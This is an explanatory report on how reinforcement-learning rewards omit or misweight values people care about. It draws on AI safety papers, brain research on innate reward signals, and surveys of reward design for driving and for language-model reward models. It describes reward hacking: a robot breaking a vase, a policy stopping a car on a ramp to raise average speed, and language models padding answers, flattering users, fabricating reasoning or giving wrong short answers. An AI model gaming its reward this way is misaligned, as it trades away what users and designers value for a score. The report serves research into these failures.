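# Omitted reward dimensions: what optimisation does to the values designers leave off the list

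## Rewards, proxies and reward vectors

An omitted reward dimension is a quality that people care about and that no part of an AI system's training score measures. The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a number for it and shifts towards whatever earned the higher number. Developers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and large language models too, once those have learned to predict text. In each case somebody has to decide what the number will count. (Animals have a comparable list, the signals that inborn brain circuits detect, but there evolution did the choosing.)

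The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot tidying an office might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Suppose the designer gives the robot one point for each gram of dust it removes and subtracts one point for each minute it spends. The vase stands on the direct path to the far corner. If the robot takes that path, it removes 50 grams in 10 minutes and breaks the vase. A detour would let it remove the same 50 grams in 12 minutes without breaking the vase.

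The rule that turns these events into points is the reward function. A policy is the behaviour that the system has learned; in the formal version it gives the probability of each action in each situation. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that each one collects. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the value of a policy π as

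J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

which is the average total reward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting (γ = 1), the direct path is worth 50 − 10 = 40 points and the detour 50 − 12 = 38.

Optimisation is the search for policies with a higher value. For Skalse and colleagues, the search only has to produce a sequence of candidate policies that tends towards higher reward, and it need not reach even a locally best policy. The standard method for neural networks is stochastic gradient descent, which changes the network's internal numbers in many small steps. A developer can also leave those numbers unchanged and instead generate many outputs and keep the ones that score best, or rewrite the prompt until the score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that all three methods can exploit the same gap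 in a scorer, such as a checker that runs the visible tests on a program but does not measure the program's use of resources. A method can exploit the gap without understanding it, as long as it can produce the behaviour and favour it.

So the robot takes the direct path because it scores two points more, regardless of what the vase is worth. Amodei and colleagues described this as implicit indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on its task.

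### Proxies and reward hacking

The people in the office care about the vase as well as dust and minutes. An attribute is one aspect of the world, or of an output, that people care about, and true utility is how good an outcome is when all attributes are included. If an intact vase is worth 30 points, the detour has a true utility of 68 and the direct path only 40. The designer's score is a proxy, meaning the measurable objective that the system optimises in place of what people want. Because this score leaves out the vase, the vase is an omitted attribute.

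Proxies are just as common outside AI. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical analysis of when proxies do harm, lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. These are useful up to a point, because people often cannot measure the thing itself. But Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the law with a cleaning robot. An office ordinarily gets cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may simply pour it down the drain. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy. Optimising the proxy can break that correlation.

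Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while true utility falls. Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The detour and the direct path are such a pair, since the direct path scores 2 points higher on the proxy and the detour scores 28 points higher on true utility. The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system may adopt any policy, including policies that choose at random, then two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that hackability does not settle whether the policy that training produces does good or harm. Hackability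 means that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering true utility, but training may not make that change.

The meaning of "reward hacking" has broadened since the older papers. Amodei and colleagues classified the broken vase as a "negative side effect" and kept "reward hacking" for cases in which the system games the score, such as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes, or one rewarded for cleaning makes messes to clean. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, counts under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions as one mechanism of reward hacking, alongside tampering with the tests. This broader sense suits omitted attributes better, because a robot that breaks the vase while doing its job quickly hasn't exploited a bug or fooled a sensor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) catalogues forms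 found in language models, including padded answers, flattery of the user and fabricated reasoning.

### From one number to a vector

The robot's score already has two components, which the designer can keep separate as a reward vector, a set of scores with one for each listed attribute. The direct path earns (50, −10) and the detour earns (50, −12). In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write the general case as (R₁, …, R_K), followed by an aggregation rule that maps the K scores to the single number the optimiser receives. The rule is most often a weighted sum, but it may also be a constraint, such as a minimum score for one attribute, or a step that puts all the scores on a common scale before adding them.

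For a language model, the scores often come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. A reward head is the part of that network that outputs the score for one listed attribute. Separate heads let a designer train on some attributes and leave out others. Li and colleagues cite ODIN, a 2024 method that gives length and quality separate heads and trains only on quality, so that the language model gains less from padding its answers. A rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader marks one at a time, serves much the same purpose.

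The vector has an advantage over the single number because anyone can read the list. An engineer who sees the columns "dust" and "time" can notice that there is no column for breakages, whereas a score of 40 doesn't show what went into it. But the list can still leave things out. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer who worries about the vase can penalise breaking it, but there may be "many different kinds of 'vase'", such as an electrical socket that the robot might short out or walls that it might damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) likewise holds that designers cannot feasibly anticipate every side effect and encode it in advance.

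Itemising can also lose information. A person who walks into the office and gives an overall judgement, without a list of criteria, will probably notice the shards on the floor. If that person instead fills in a form with one box for dust and one for time, they will have nowhere to record the shards.

### Three faults in a reward

A reward can go wrong because an attribute is missing, because a listed attribute is badly measured, or because the listed attributes have the wrong weights. People often confuse these problems, which have different remedies.

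The proxy leaves out the vase, so it is what Neth calls a subset proxy, one that depends on only some of the attributes that matter. Measuring dust and time more precisely would not help, because the robot would still take the direct path. Changing the weights would not help either, because both routes remove the same dust and the direct one is faster, so it scores higher for any positive weight on time.

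A designer can also put the right value on the list but measure it badly. If the robot's own camera counts the dust, throwing a sheet over a dirty patch earns as much reward as cleaning it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a clear example from a traffic simulation, in which a learned policy controlled a car merging onto a highway. The aim was to shorten commutes, but the proxy was high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it lengthened the average commute because the car on the ramp never got anywhere.

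A reward can include everything that matters and measure it accurately, but still give it the wrong weights. Say the robot can clean thoroughly (50 grams in 12 minutes) or skim (30 grams in 5 minutes), and earns one point per gram. If each minute deducts one point, the thorough job wins by 38 to 25. If each minute deducts five, skimming wins by 5 to −10. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call a proxy that includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates a tradeoff proxy. In their small example, people value 2a + b and the system optimises a + 2b. In another, a restaurant agent buys ingredients on a fixed budget and tracks both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxies for this agent reach their maximum when satisfaction is completely gone, even though each of them counts satisfaction as a good.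 Including every attribute therefore doesn't guarantee that each is preserved, though in their model it does ensure that the system heads for outcomes in which no attribute could rise without another falling.

The rule that combines the scores can fail in a related way. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model solved a remainder problem in 205 tokens when trained on correctness alone, but gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens when trained on the sum of the two rewards. Neither reward was faulty, but brevity was far easier to achieve than correctness. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse without preventing it. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked much better.

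None of the three faults is necessarily harmful. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a different cleaning robot, which has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen never ranks a worse job above a better one. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Incorrect weights can also be harmless or harmful. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that weights them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. Their rule of thumb is that a designer may overlook details as long as together they matter no more than any single detail the reward includes.

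The boundaries between these faults are not sharp, and other authors draw them differently. Pan and colleagues sorted their nine faulty rewards into misweighting, "ontological" errors (a different quantity stands in for the same concept) and errors of scope (the reward measures the right quantity in only part of the territory). A city makes an error of scope if it monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion into side streets. This could equally be described as measuring congestion badly or as omitting an attribute, congestion in side streets, depending on how finely the attributes are divided. Two of the rewards they classed as ontological are plainly omissions as this report uses the term. One leaves out the political cost of pandemic restrictions, and the other leaves out the economic cost of treating diabetes. By the paper's own count, both led to lower true reward, compared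 with only one of the four misweighted rewards. These counts are far too small to rank the faults by danger, but they do show that omission has done damage in trained systems as well as in theory.

### One more head

The obvious repair for a missing attribute is to list it. Suppose the designer adds a head that gives 30 points for an intact vase. Suppose also that a third route squeezes between the vase and the wall, takes 11 minutes and gouges the plaster. The people in the office value an unmarked wall at 20 points. Every route still removes 50 grams of dust.

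| Route | Minutes | Damage | Reward, dust and time | Reward with vase head | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 10 | vase | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Along the wall | 11 | wall | 39 | 69 | 69 |
| Detour | 12 | none | 38 | 68 | 88 |

With two reward heads, the robot breaks the vase, and the outcome falls 28 points short of the best one. Adding a third head reduces the shortfall to 19 points, but the robot now gouges the wall, which is still missing from the list. If the wall were worth 40 points instead of 20, adding the third head would have increased the shortfall from 28 points to 39.

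One question is what happens to an unmeasured attribute when a system optimises only the attributes that its heads measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions the unmeasured attribute falls to its lowest possible value, so the importance of the result depends largely on how often those conditions hold. Another question is whether adding a head for that attribute reduces the loss or moves it to the next attribute that nobody listed.

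## The brain's innate signals and what they leave out

Animals also learn from reward, but no engineer chose what their rewards measure. A newborn baby already likes sweetness, and animals find thirst and injury unpleasant without having to learn this. Each of these reactions depends on an innate signal, a quantity that brain circuits specified by the genome detect without learning. Innate signals play the same role for an animal as the "dust" and "time" scores did for the cleaning robot. The animal's list is much longer, and natural selection has revised it for hundreds of millions of years, so its gaps help show how complete any such list can be.

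### A learner and its fixed signals

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts according to whether they learn from scratch. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Like a neural network with random settings, it produces little of use early in life, until experience shapes it. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It runs reflexes that have to work from birth, and it sends the learning subsystem the rewards and other training signals that determine what it learns. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

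Byrnes separates the brain's parts by how they work and not by their age, although the division resembles the discredited idea of a primitive "lizard brain" underneath a modern one. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopt his scheme and point out that the ancestor of all vertebrates had both subsystems. They place innate drives towards compassion, social bonding and curiosity in the steering subsystem, alongside cruder urges.

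This arrangement limits what an innate signal can measure. It can measure sweetness because sugar binds to receptors on the tongue, and nerves carry the result to a fixed place in the brainstem. Genes can specify the receptor, the nerve and its destination, and so attach a reward to sugar before the animal has eaten. An innate signal cannot measure human flourishing, because people who learn that concept store it in the cortex, where experience determines which cells represent what. The cells that represent it differ from one brain to the next, and some brains never form the concept, so no gene can specify a connection from those cells to a reward circuit.

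The same restriction applies to vision. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice run from it by instinct. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical cells will do so. The instinct relies instead on the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem with its own visual input and simple, built-in detectors.

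Survival and reproduction are unsuitable as rewards because they come too late to teach an animal anything. According to Asterisk, evolution instead produced intermediate rewards for things such as food, warmth, play and exploration. In AI terms, each of these is a proxy. Sweetness, for example, was a good proxy for energy as long as most sweet things were fruit.

### Counting cell types

Nobody has counted the brain's innate signals, but two atlases of the mouse brain offer indirect evidence of how many there are. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 locations by which genes were active and found 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons. The variety was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla, all of which belong to Byrnes's steering subsystem.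 In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) used about 4 million cells and found 5,322 clusters with a similar distribution. The cortex and its neighbouring structures have several times the volume of any other major region but contained only an intermediate number of clusters.

Chen and Macosko propose that the two subsystems grow in different ways. A general-purpose learner can expand by adding copies of the same unit, which may be how the human cortex became twice the size of the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. But a new reflex or drive needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, and therefore its own kinds of cell. On this view, the variety of cells in the steering subsystem encodes a high-dimensional reward function, meaning a reward vector with many components. They support the idea that particular cells carry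 particular rewards and penalties with rodent experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells produced thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation.

This is still a hypothesis, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The evidence for it is less independent than it looks, because both authors also worked on the Langlieb atlas and they credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems. More importantly, a type of cell is not the same thing as a dimension of reward. Swallowing, one of their own examples, takes specialised cells in a brainstem circuit to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, but those cells need not reward anything.

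The counts also depend on how finely one divides the cells. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble each other more closely than clusters in the cortex do. They suggest that the lower parts of the brain handle survival, are very old, and have not changed much, whereas Chen and Macosko expect selection to keep producing new cell types there. The atlases make it likely that the steering subsystem contains hundreds of specialised circuits, but they do not show how many of those circuits supply reward.

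### How selection makes the list

Whatever its length, nobody had to draw the list up. Animals inherited slightly different reward circuits, and some of them left more offspring than others. Dehydration kills an animal whether or not anyone has thought of water as an attribute, so selection favoured circuits that made thirst unpleasant. The test applied to whole organisms over whole lifetimes, and in that sense it covered everything that affected reproduction. (It covered nothing else. Reproductive success is not what people care about, so a list that served it perfectly could still omit a good deal of true utility.)

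In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) imitated this process with a computer search. Their simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and the corners changed from one simulated world to the next. Each step on which the animal was not hungry added one point to its fitness, their stand-in for reproductive success. Drinking added no points, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step.

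The animal did not learn from fitness. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from a separate reward function, which gave one number for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 such functions, let animals live out their lives under each one, and compared the average fitness. The best function they found was this:

| State of the animal | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
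|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

While the animal is hungry, which is nearly always, thirst lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 points per step. A hungry animal's fitness is the same whether or not it is thirsty, but every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. With the penalty, the animal learned early that water was worth visiting, and it learned a route back and forth between the two corners. Fitness was highly sensitive to the size of the penalty, peaking at 0.04 and falling on either side. Some functions rewarded relief from thirst so much that the animal drank plenty but ate too little.

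In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general form of the search. For a learner A, the best reward function r* is the one that produces the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is the history of one lifetime spent learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and the average E is taken over the environments the learner might be born into. The formula nests one search inside another. Within a lifetime, the learner searches for behaviour that earns reward, and an outer search over many lifetimes finds rewards that lead to fitness. Fitness is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than using fitness as the reward. It often does better because it guides a learner with limited time and abilities.

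Both papers report a second experiment, in which the food was inside two boxes. A box stayed half-open for one step after the animal opened it, and the prey escaped unless the animal ate it then. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could not add to its fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made the half-open state less unpleasant than other hungry states (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Animals with this reward opened boxes throughout the empty period and were ready when the food arrived, whereas animals with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point. The search measured only eating, but it selected a reward for something like play. Here too, some of the losing functions went too far, and their animals opened boxes more often than the winner's but did not take the time to eat.

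Selection can also work without a central calculation of fitness. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates agents that inherit a reward function from a parent and search for food in a simple physical world. Each agent's age and energy determine whether it dies or reproduces, so reward functions that help a population grow should spread.

The experiments by Singh and colleagues reproduce only part of what evolution did, because the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on. In the first world those features were hunger and thirst. The search found good values for them, but it could not have found a thirst penalty if the researchers had left thirst out. The best animal would then have treated thirsty and watered states alike, and such animals collected less fitness. Biological evolution can add a feature by producing a new detector, but this requires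 suitable mutations and a long time. Animals without the detector must also die or fail to breed often enough for selection to favour it.

### Three gaps in the innate list

A danger that rarely affected human ancestors, or that another signal already covered, may have no signal of its own. Low oxygen is nearly such a case. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, which makes the blood and the fluid around the brain more acidic as it builds up. Sensors in the neck respond to low oxygen only weakly until the shortage is severe. At ground level this hardly matters, because someone who is suffocating usually runs short of oxygen and accumulates carbon dioxide at the same time, so detecting either one protects against both.

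At high altitude, oxygen can run low without carbon dioxide building up. A pilot whose cabin loses pressure takes in too little oxygen but continues to breathe out carbon dioxide, and breathing faster removes even more of it. The alarming sensation of suffocation may never come, because oxygen is the attribute the brain's innate signal omits. Many people feel well, or even cheerful, while their judgement fails, and they may pass out without reaching for a mask. Air forces therefore train people in low-pressure chambers to recognise their own early symptoms, such as tingling fingers or narrowed vision. Breathing pure nitrogen at ground level is dangerous for the same reason.

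Nutrients are a second case, since people have a specific appetite for some, such as salt, but not for others. *A Great Craving for Salt by a Child with Cortico-Adrenal Insufficiency* (Wilkins and Richter, 1940) describes a three-year-old boy whose adrenal glands had failed, so his body could not retain salt. At home he ate large amounts of it, and this craving, which nobody had taught him, kept him alive. His doctors did not know what was wrong and put him on an ordinary hospital diet, and he died within days.

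Humans have no known innate appetite for vitamin C, although a person who gets none of it for a few months develops scurvy and eventually dies. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans lack a working copy of one of the necessary genes, probably because their primate ancestors ate so much fruit that losing it did no harm. The same diet may explain the missing appetite, since anyone who sought out sweet fruit got the vitamin as well. Ships' surgeons recorded that sailors with scurvy longed for fruit and greens, but nobody has traced this craving to a detector for the vitamin. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind had to compare six treatments on twelve sick sailors to find that oranges and lemons worked.

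Sweetness no longer guarantees the vitamin, because refined sugar has the taste without the rest of the fruit. Chen and Macosko cite sugar as a case of an innate drive that misfires when the environment changes. They compare it with caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day. The plants that caribou eat respond to temperature, so a warming climate changes when the food is available but not when the herds migrate.

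Protein is a more complicated case, because people do have an appetite for it. Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer (2005), in *Obesity: The Protein Leverage Hypothesis*, argued that people regulate their protein intake more tightly than fat and carbohydrate. On their account, someone on a low-protein diet keeps eating until they have had enough protein, and so takes in surplus energy. If E is the energy a person eats and p is the share of it that comes from protein, full leverage keeps E × p constant.

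A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, 15% of them from protein, gets 300 kilocalories, or 75 grams, of protein. If protein's share falls to 10%, the person needs 3,000 kilocalories to get the same 75 grams. Full leverage therefore predicts that energy intake will rise by 50%.

Alison Gosby and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans*. They let 22 lean volunteers eat as much as they wanted over four-day periods, from menus with 10%, 15% or 25% protein, matched for taste and variety. When protein fell from 15% to 10%, energy intake rose by 12%, mostly through savoury snacks between meals. For the person in the example, that means eating 2,240 kilocalories and 56 grams of protein. Without the extra eating they would have had 50 grams, so it recovered 6 of the 25 missing grams, about a quarter of what full leverage predicts. Raising protein from 15% to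 25% did not change energy intake, which suggests that the effect mainly protects against shortage.

This third case is only partly an omission, because the body does register energy, through fullness and hormones from fat tissue. Those signals did not fully restrain the volunteers' eating when protein was scarce. The case looks more like a tradeoff proxy, with an exchange rate between protein and energy that suits some diets better than others. Four days is too short to establish how much weight people would gain or whether their appetites would adjust.

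### What learned predictors add

People now carry oxygen and take vitamin C, so they can value things for which they have no innate signal. Byrnes explains this with learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum and nearby areas. Each learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears. There may be hundreds or thousands of them.

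A predictor starts with inputs from many cells in the learning subsystem. Suppose its target is the signal for sweetness. When a child eats a toffee, the signal arrives, and the predictor strengthens its connections to the cells that were active just before. Connections that don't help the prediction weaken. Eventually, just thinking of the sweet shop activates the predictor, and the steering subsystem can respond to that prediction even though it has no representation of shops. In the same way, a hardwired circuit can react to money, reputation or an exam result, as long as the learning subsystem has connected these with something the circuit detects.

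Asterisk illustrates the process with laughter. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe setting, as when a parent tickles a baby. A predictor learns which situations produce that combination. Over the years these situations become more abstract, until an adult laughs at an awkward remark. The same innate circuit still supplies the signal that corrects the predictor.

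An experiment on rats shows a learned prediction and an innate need working together. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats to avoid a lever that appeared just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water. They then used drugs to make the rats short of salt, which the rats had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. Byrnes thinks that one predictor still forecast an unpleasant outcome while another forecast the taste of salt, and that the steering subsystem overrode the first because the body needed salt.

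Predictors greatly extend the range of things a person can value, but they do not add a ground-truth signal, meaning one that can correct the others. A predictor learns from the difference between its forecast and an innate signal. If the innate signal stops coming, the forecast decays. Singh and colleagues describe a matching result in psychology: something that is rewarding only through its association with food loses its appeal unless food follows it often enough. Exploration, however, stays appealing without being paired with food. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar places. Most psychologists concluded that exploration has a reward of its own.

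The pilot in the low-pressure chamber can learn to treat tingling fingers as an alarm because an instructor has explained what they mean, and because fear of death and respect for instructors already connect to innate signals. The training doesn't give the pilot an oxygen sensor, so if the symptoms differ on another day, or the shortage impairs the judgement needed to recognise them, no innate alarm will warn the pilot instead. Learned values can cover an omitted attribute only after somebody has discovered that it matters and the person has learned this in a form their existing signals respond to, and sailors died of scurvy for centuries before that happened.

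All this depends on a theory that Asterisk, though sympathetic, calls "far from validated in its details". Some biological findings fit it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate training signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the tutor's song that the bird has memorised, so a learned memory can help generate the reward. These findings indicate that brains use several training signals, some computed from learned material, but they do not show that human values develop the way Byrnes describes.

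### Proxy failure in biology

Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and colleagues (2024) placed cases like these in a general theory in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*, an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In their account, a "regulator" has a goal that it cannot observe directly, so it rewards or selects "agents" by a proxy. The dead rats of the title come from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails and residents cut the tails off live rats, which could then go on breeding. John and colleagues argue that whenever reward or selection depends on an imperfect proxy, there is pressure for the proxy to become a worse guide to the goal, even if the agents are incapable of intending anything.

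Two of John and colleagues' main examples are biological. The brain uses dopamine signals as a proxy for the value of what an animal does, and addictive drugs raise the signal without providing the value. Peahens choose mates partly by their tails, which favours males that put more into their tails whether or not they are healthier. In both cases the failure is usually partial. A male whose tail is too heavy gets eaten, and a peahen that chooses poor mates leaves fewer surviving offspring, so selection acts on the preference as well as on the tail. The paper also describes a "proxy treadmill", in which the regulator improves its measure, the agents adapt to the new one, and the process starts again. A designer who keeps adding reward heads may go through the same cycle.

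The theory covers a wider class of failures than omission. The Hanoi bounty measured the wrong thing from the start, and a drug interferes with the measurement itself. The carbon dioxide signal failed because the pilot entered an environment where carbon dioxide and oxygen no longer changed together, not because any agent learned to exploit it. A list can therefore fail through a change of surroundings alone.

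Commentators disputed whether biological systems have goals in the sense the theory requires. The officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and could see that their scheme had failed, but natural selection has no goals. Whether a long tail counts as a failure therefore depends on whether one judges it by the survival of the male, the offspring of the female or the prospects of the species. This objection weakens the claim that one mechanism operates in brains, markets and mating, but it has less force for AI systems, whose designers and users have goals against which to judge a proxy. Some critics treated the problem as largely solved and others as insoluble. Several favoured using a variety of measures rather than relying on one. The brain already has a variety of signals, which protect people well against thirst, cold and injury but give a pilot in thin air very little warning of a lack of oxygen.

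## How designers tell a system what to value

The designer of an AI system has to turn values into a number, and there are four common ways to do it. A designer can write reward terms by hand, train a reward model with a fixed set of heads, attach a rubric to each prompt, or collect overall judgements and learn a single score from them. The choice of method determines who decides which values are included, and therefore which are likely to be left out.

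### Reward terms written by hand

Research on self-driving cars offers a well-documented example. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They examined ten of these closely, and wrote to the researchers for details that the papers had left out. In each case the researchers had chosen a few measurable quantities and combined them, usually by addition. The paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA used

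r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms penalise overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane.

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that matter in driving: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car, such as pollution. They did not count how many of these the ten papers' rewards omit, but a comparison shows that none has a term for fuel, wear or pollution. Only one has a term meant to make the ride smooth, a deduction of 0.1 points whenever the car accelerates or brakes, although some others discourage sharp steering or lane changes. Two have no collision term, but one was for a racing game, and in the other task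 a collision appears to have been impossible.

Official measures can be even narrower. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement of the autonomous mode, and this measure covers only two of the eight attributes.

A designer could list an attribute and still give it little weight. In the CARLA formula, wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, and advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre adds the same amount. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. Of the nine papers whose rewards allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher than staying parked as long as the car crashed no more than about once per kilometre. These figures depend on assumptions about routes and speeds, but Knox and colleagues did not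 expect reasonable changes to those assumptions to alter the overall result.

The lists also included things that nobody wants for their own sake. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, designers rewarded driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or overtaking, to try to speed up learning. The racing-game researchers acknowledged that their cars missed the best line through the track partly because the reward favoured staying in the middle.

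### How experts revise their rewards

Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a policy, looked at what it did and adjusted the terms or weights. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 experts surveyed had also designed their latest reward function this way.

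Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design reward functions. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. The task used a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated world of food and water, where an animal should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The animal cannot eat while thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and assign a numerical reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

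The participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one that did not encode the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

A common mistake was to rate each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the points would add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water forever and drink. The animal gets 0.3 points for nearly every step there, but on a long walk to the food it risks becoming thirsty while still hungry, which gives −1 per step.

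Many participants also fitted the reward too closely to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over a reward that performed much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

This was a single toy problem, and it was easier than most real ones because the researchers supplied both the attributes and the true goal. Designers could not forget an attribute such as thirst, so their mistakes were in the weights. But how designers revise a reward also affects what they omit. A designer who works by trial and error adds a term after seeing behaviour that looks wrong. A simulated car that burns too much fuel looks fine on the screen, so the designer has no reason to add fuel to the reward.

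### Fixed sets of reward heads

Quantities such as metres and collisions are of little use for judging an essay or a piece of advice, so developers of language models often ask people to rate answers on several named attributes. They then train a reward model to predict the ratings. If r is the vector of human ratings for an answer y to a prompt x, and R(x, y) is the vector that the heads produce, training minimises the average squared error

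E‖R(x, y) − r‖².

The people who build a dataset choose which attributes its answers are rated on. *HelpSteer* (2023), an early and widely used dataset that Nvidia researchers worked on, has about 37,000 answers rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. All its raters lived in the United States, and all its text is in English. Its creators warn that the ratings probably reflect what Americans consider helpful.

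ArmoRM, the reward model described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has 19 heads trained on eight datasets. Five heads score the same attributes as HelpSteer. Another five cover instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness again and an overall score. Five score computer code on complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability. One covers safety, and the remaining three give general quality scores. No head specifically measures flattery or the effects of months of conversation on a user.

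A separate network in ArmoRM sets the weights of the heads according to the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in a request for a poem. But the network can only distribute weight among the 19 heads, so it cannot weight an attribute that has no head.

A model can also measure fewer distinct qualities than it has heads. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a successor dataset with the same five attributes, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94. One rating therefore accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other, and the two heads together measure little more than either does alone.

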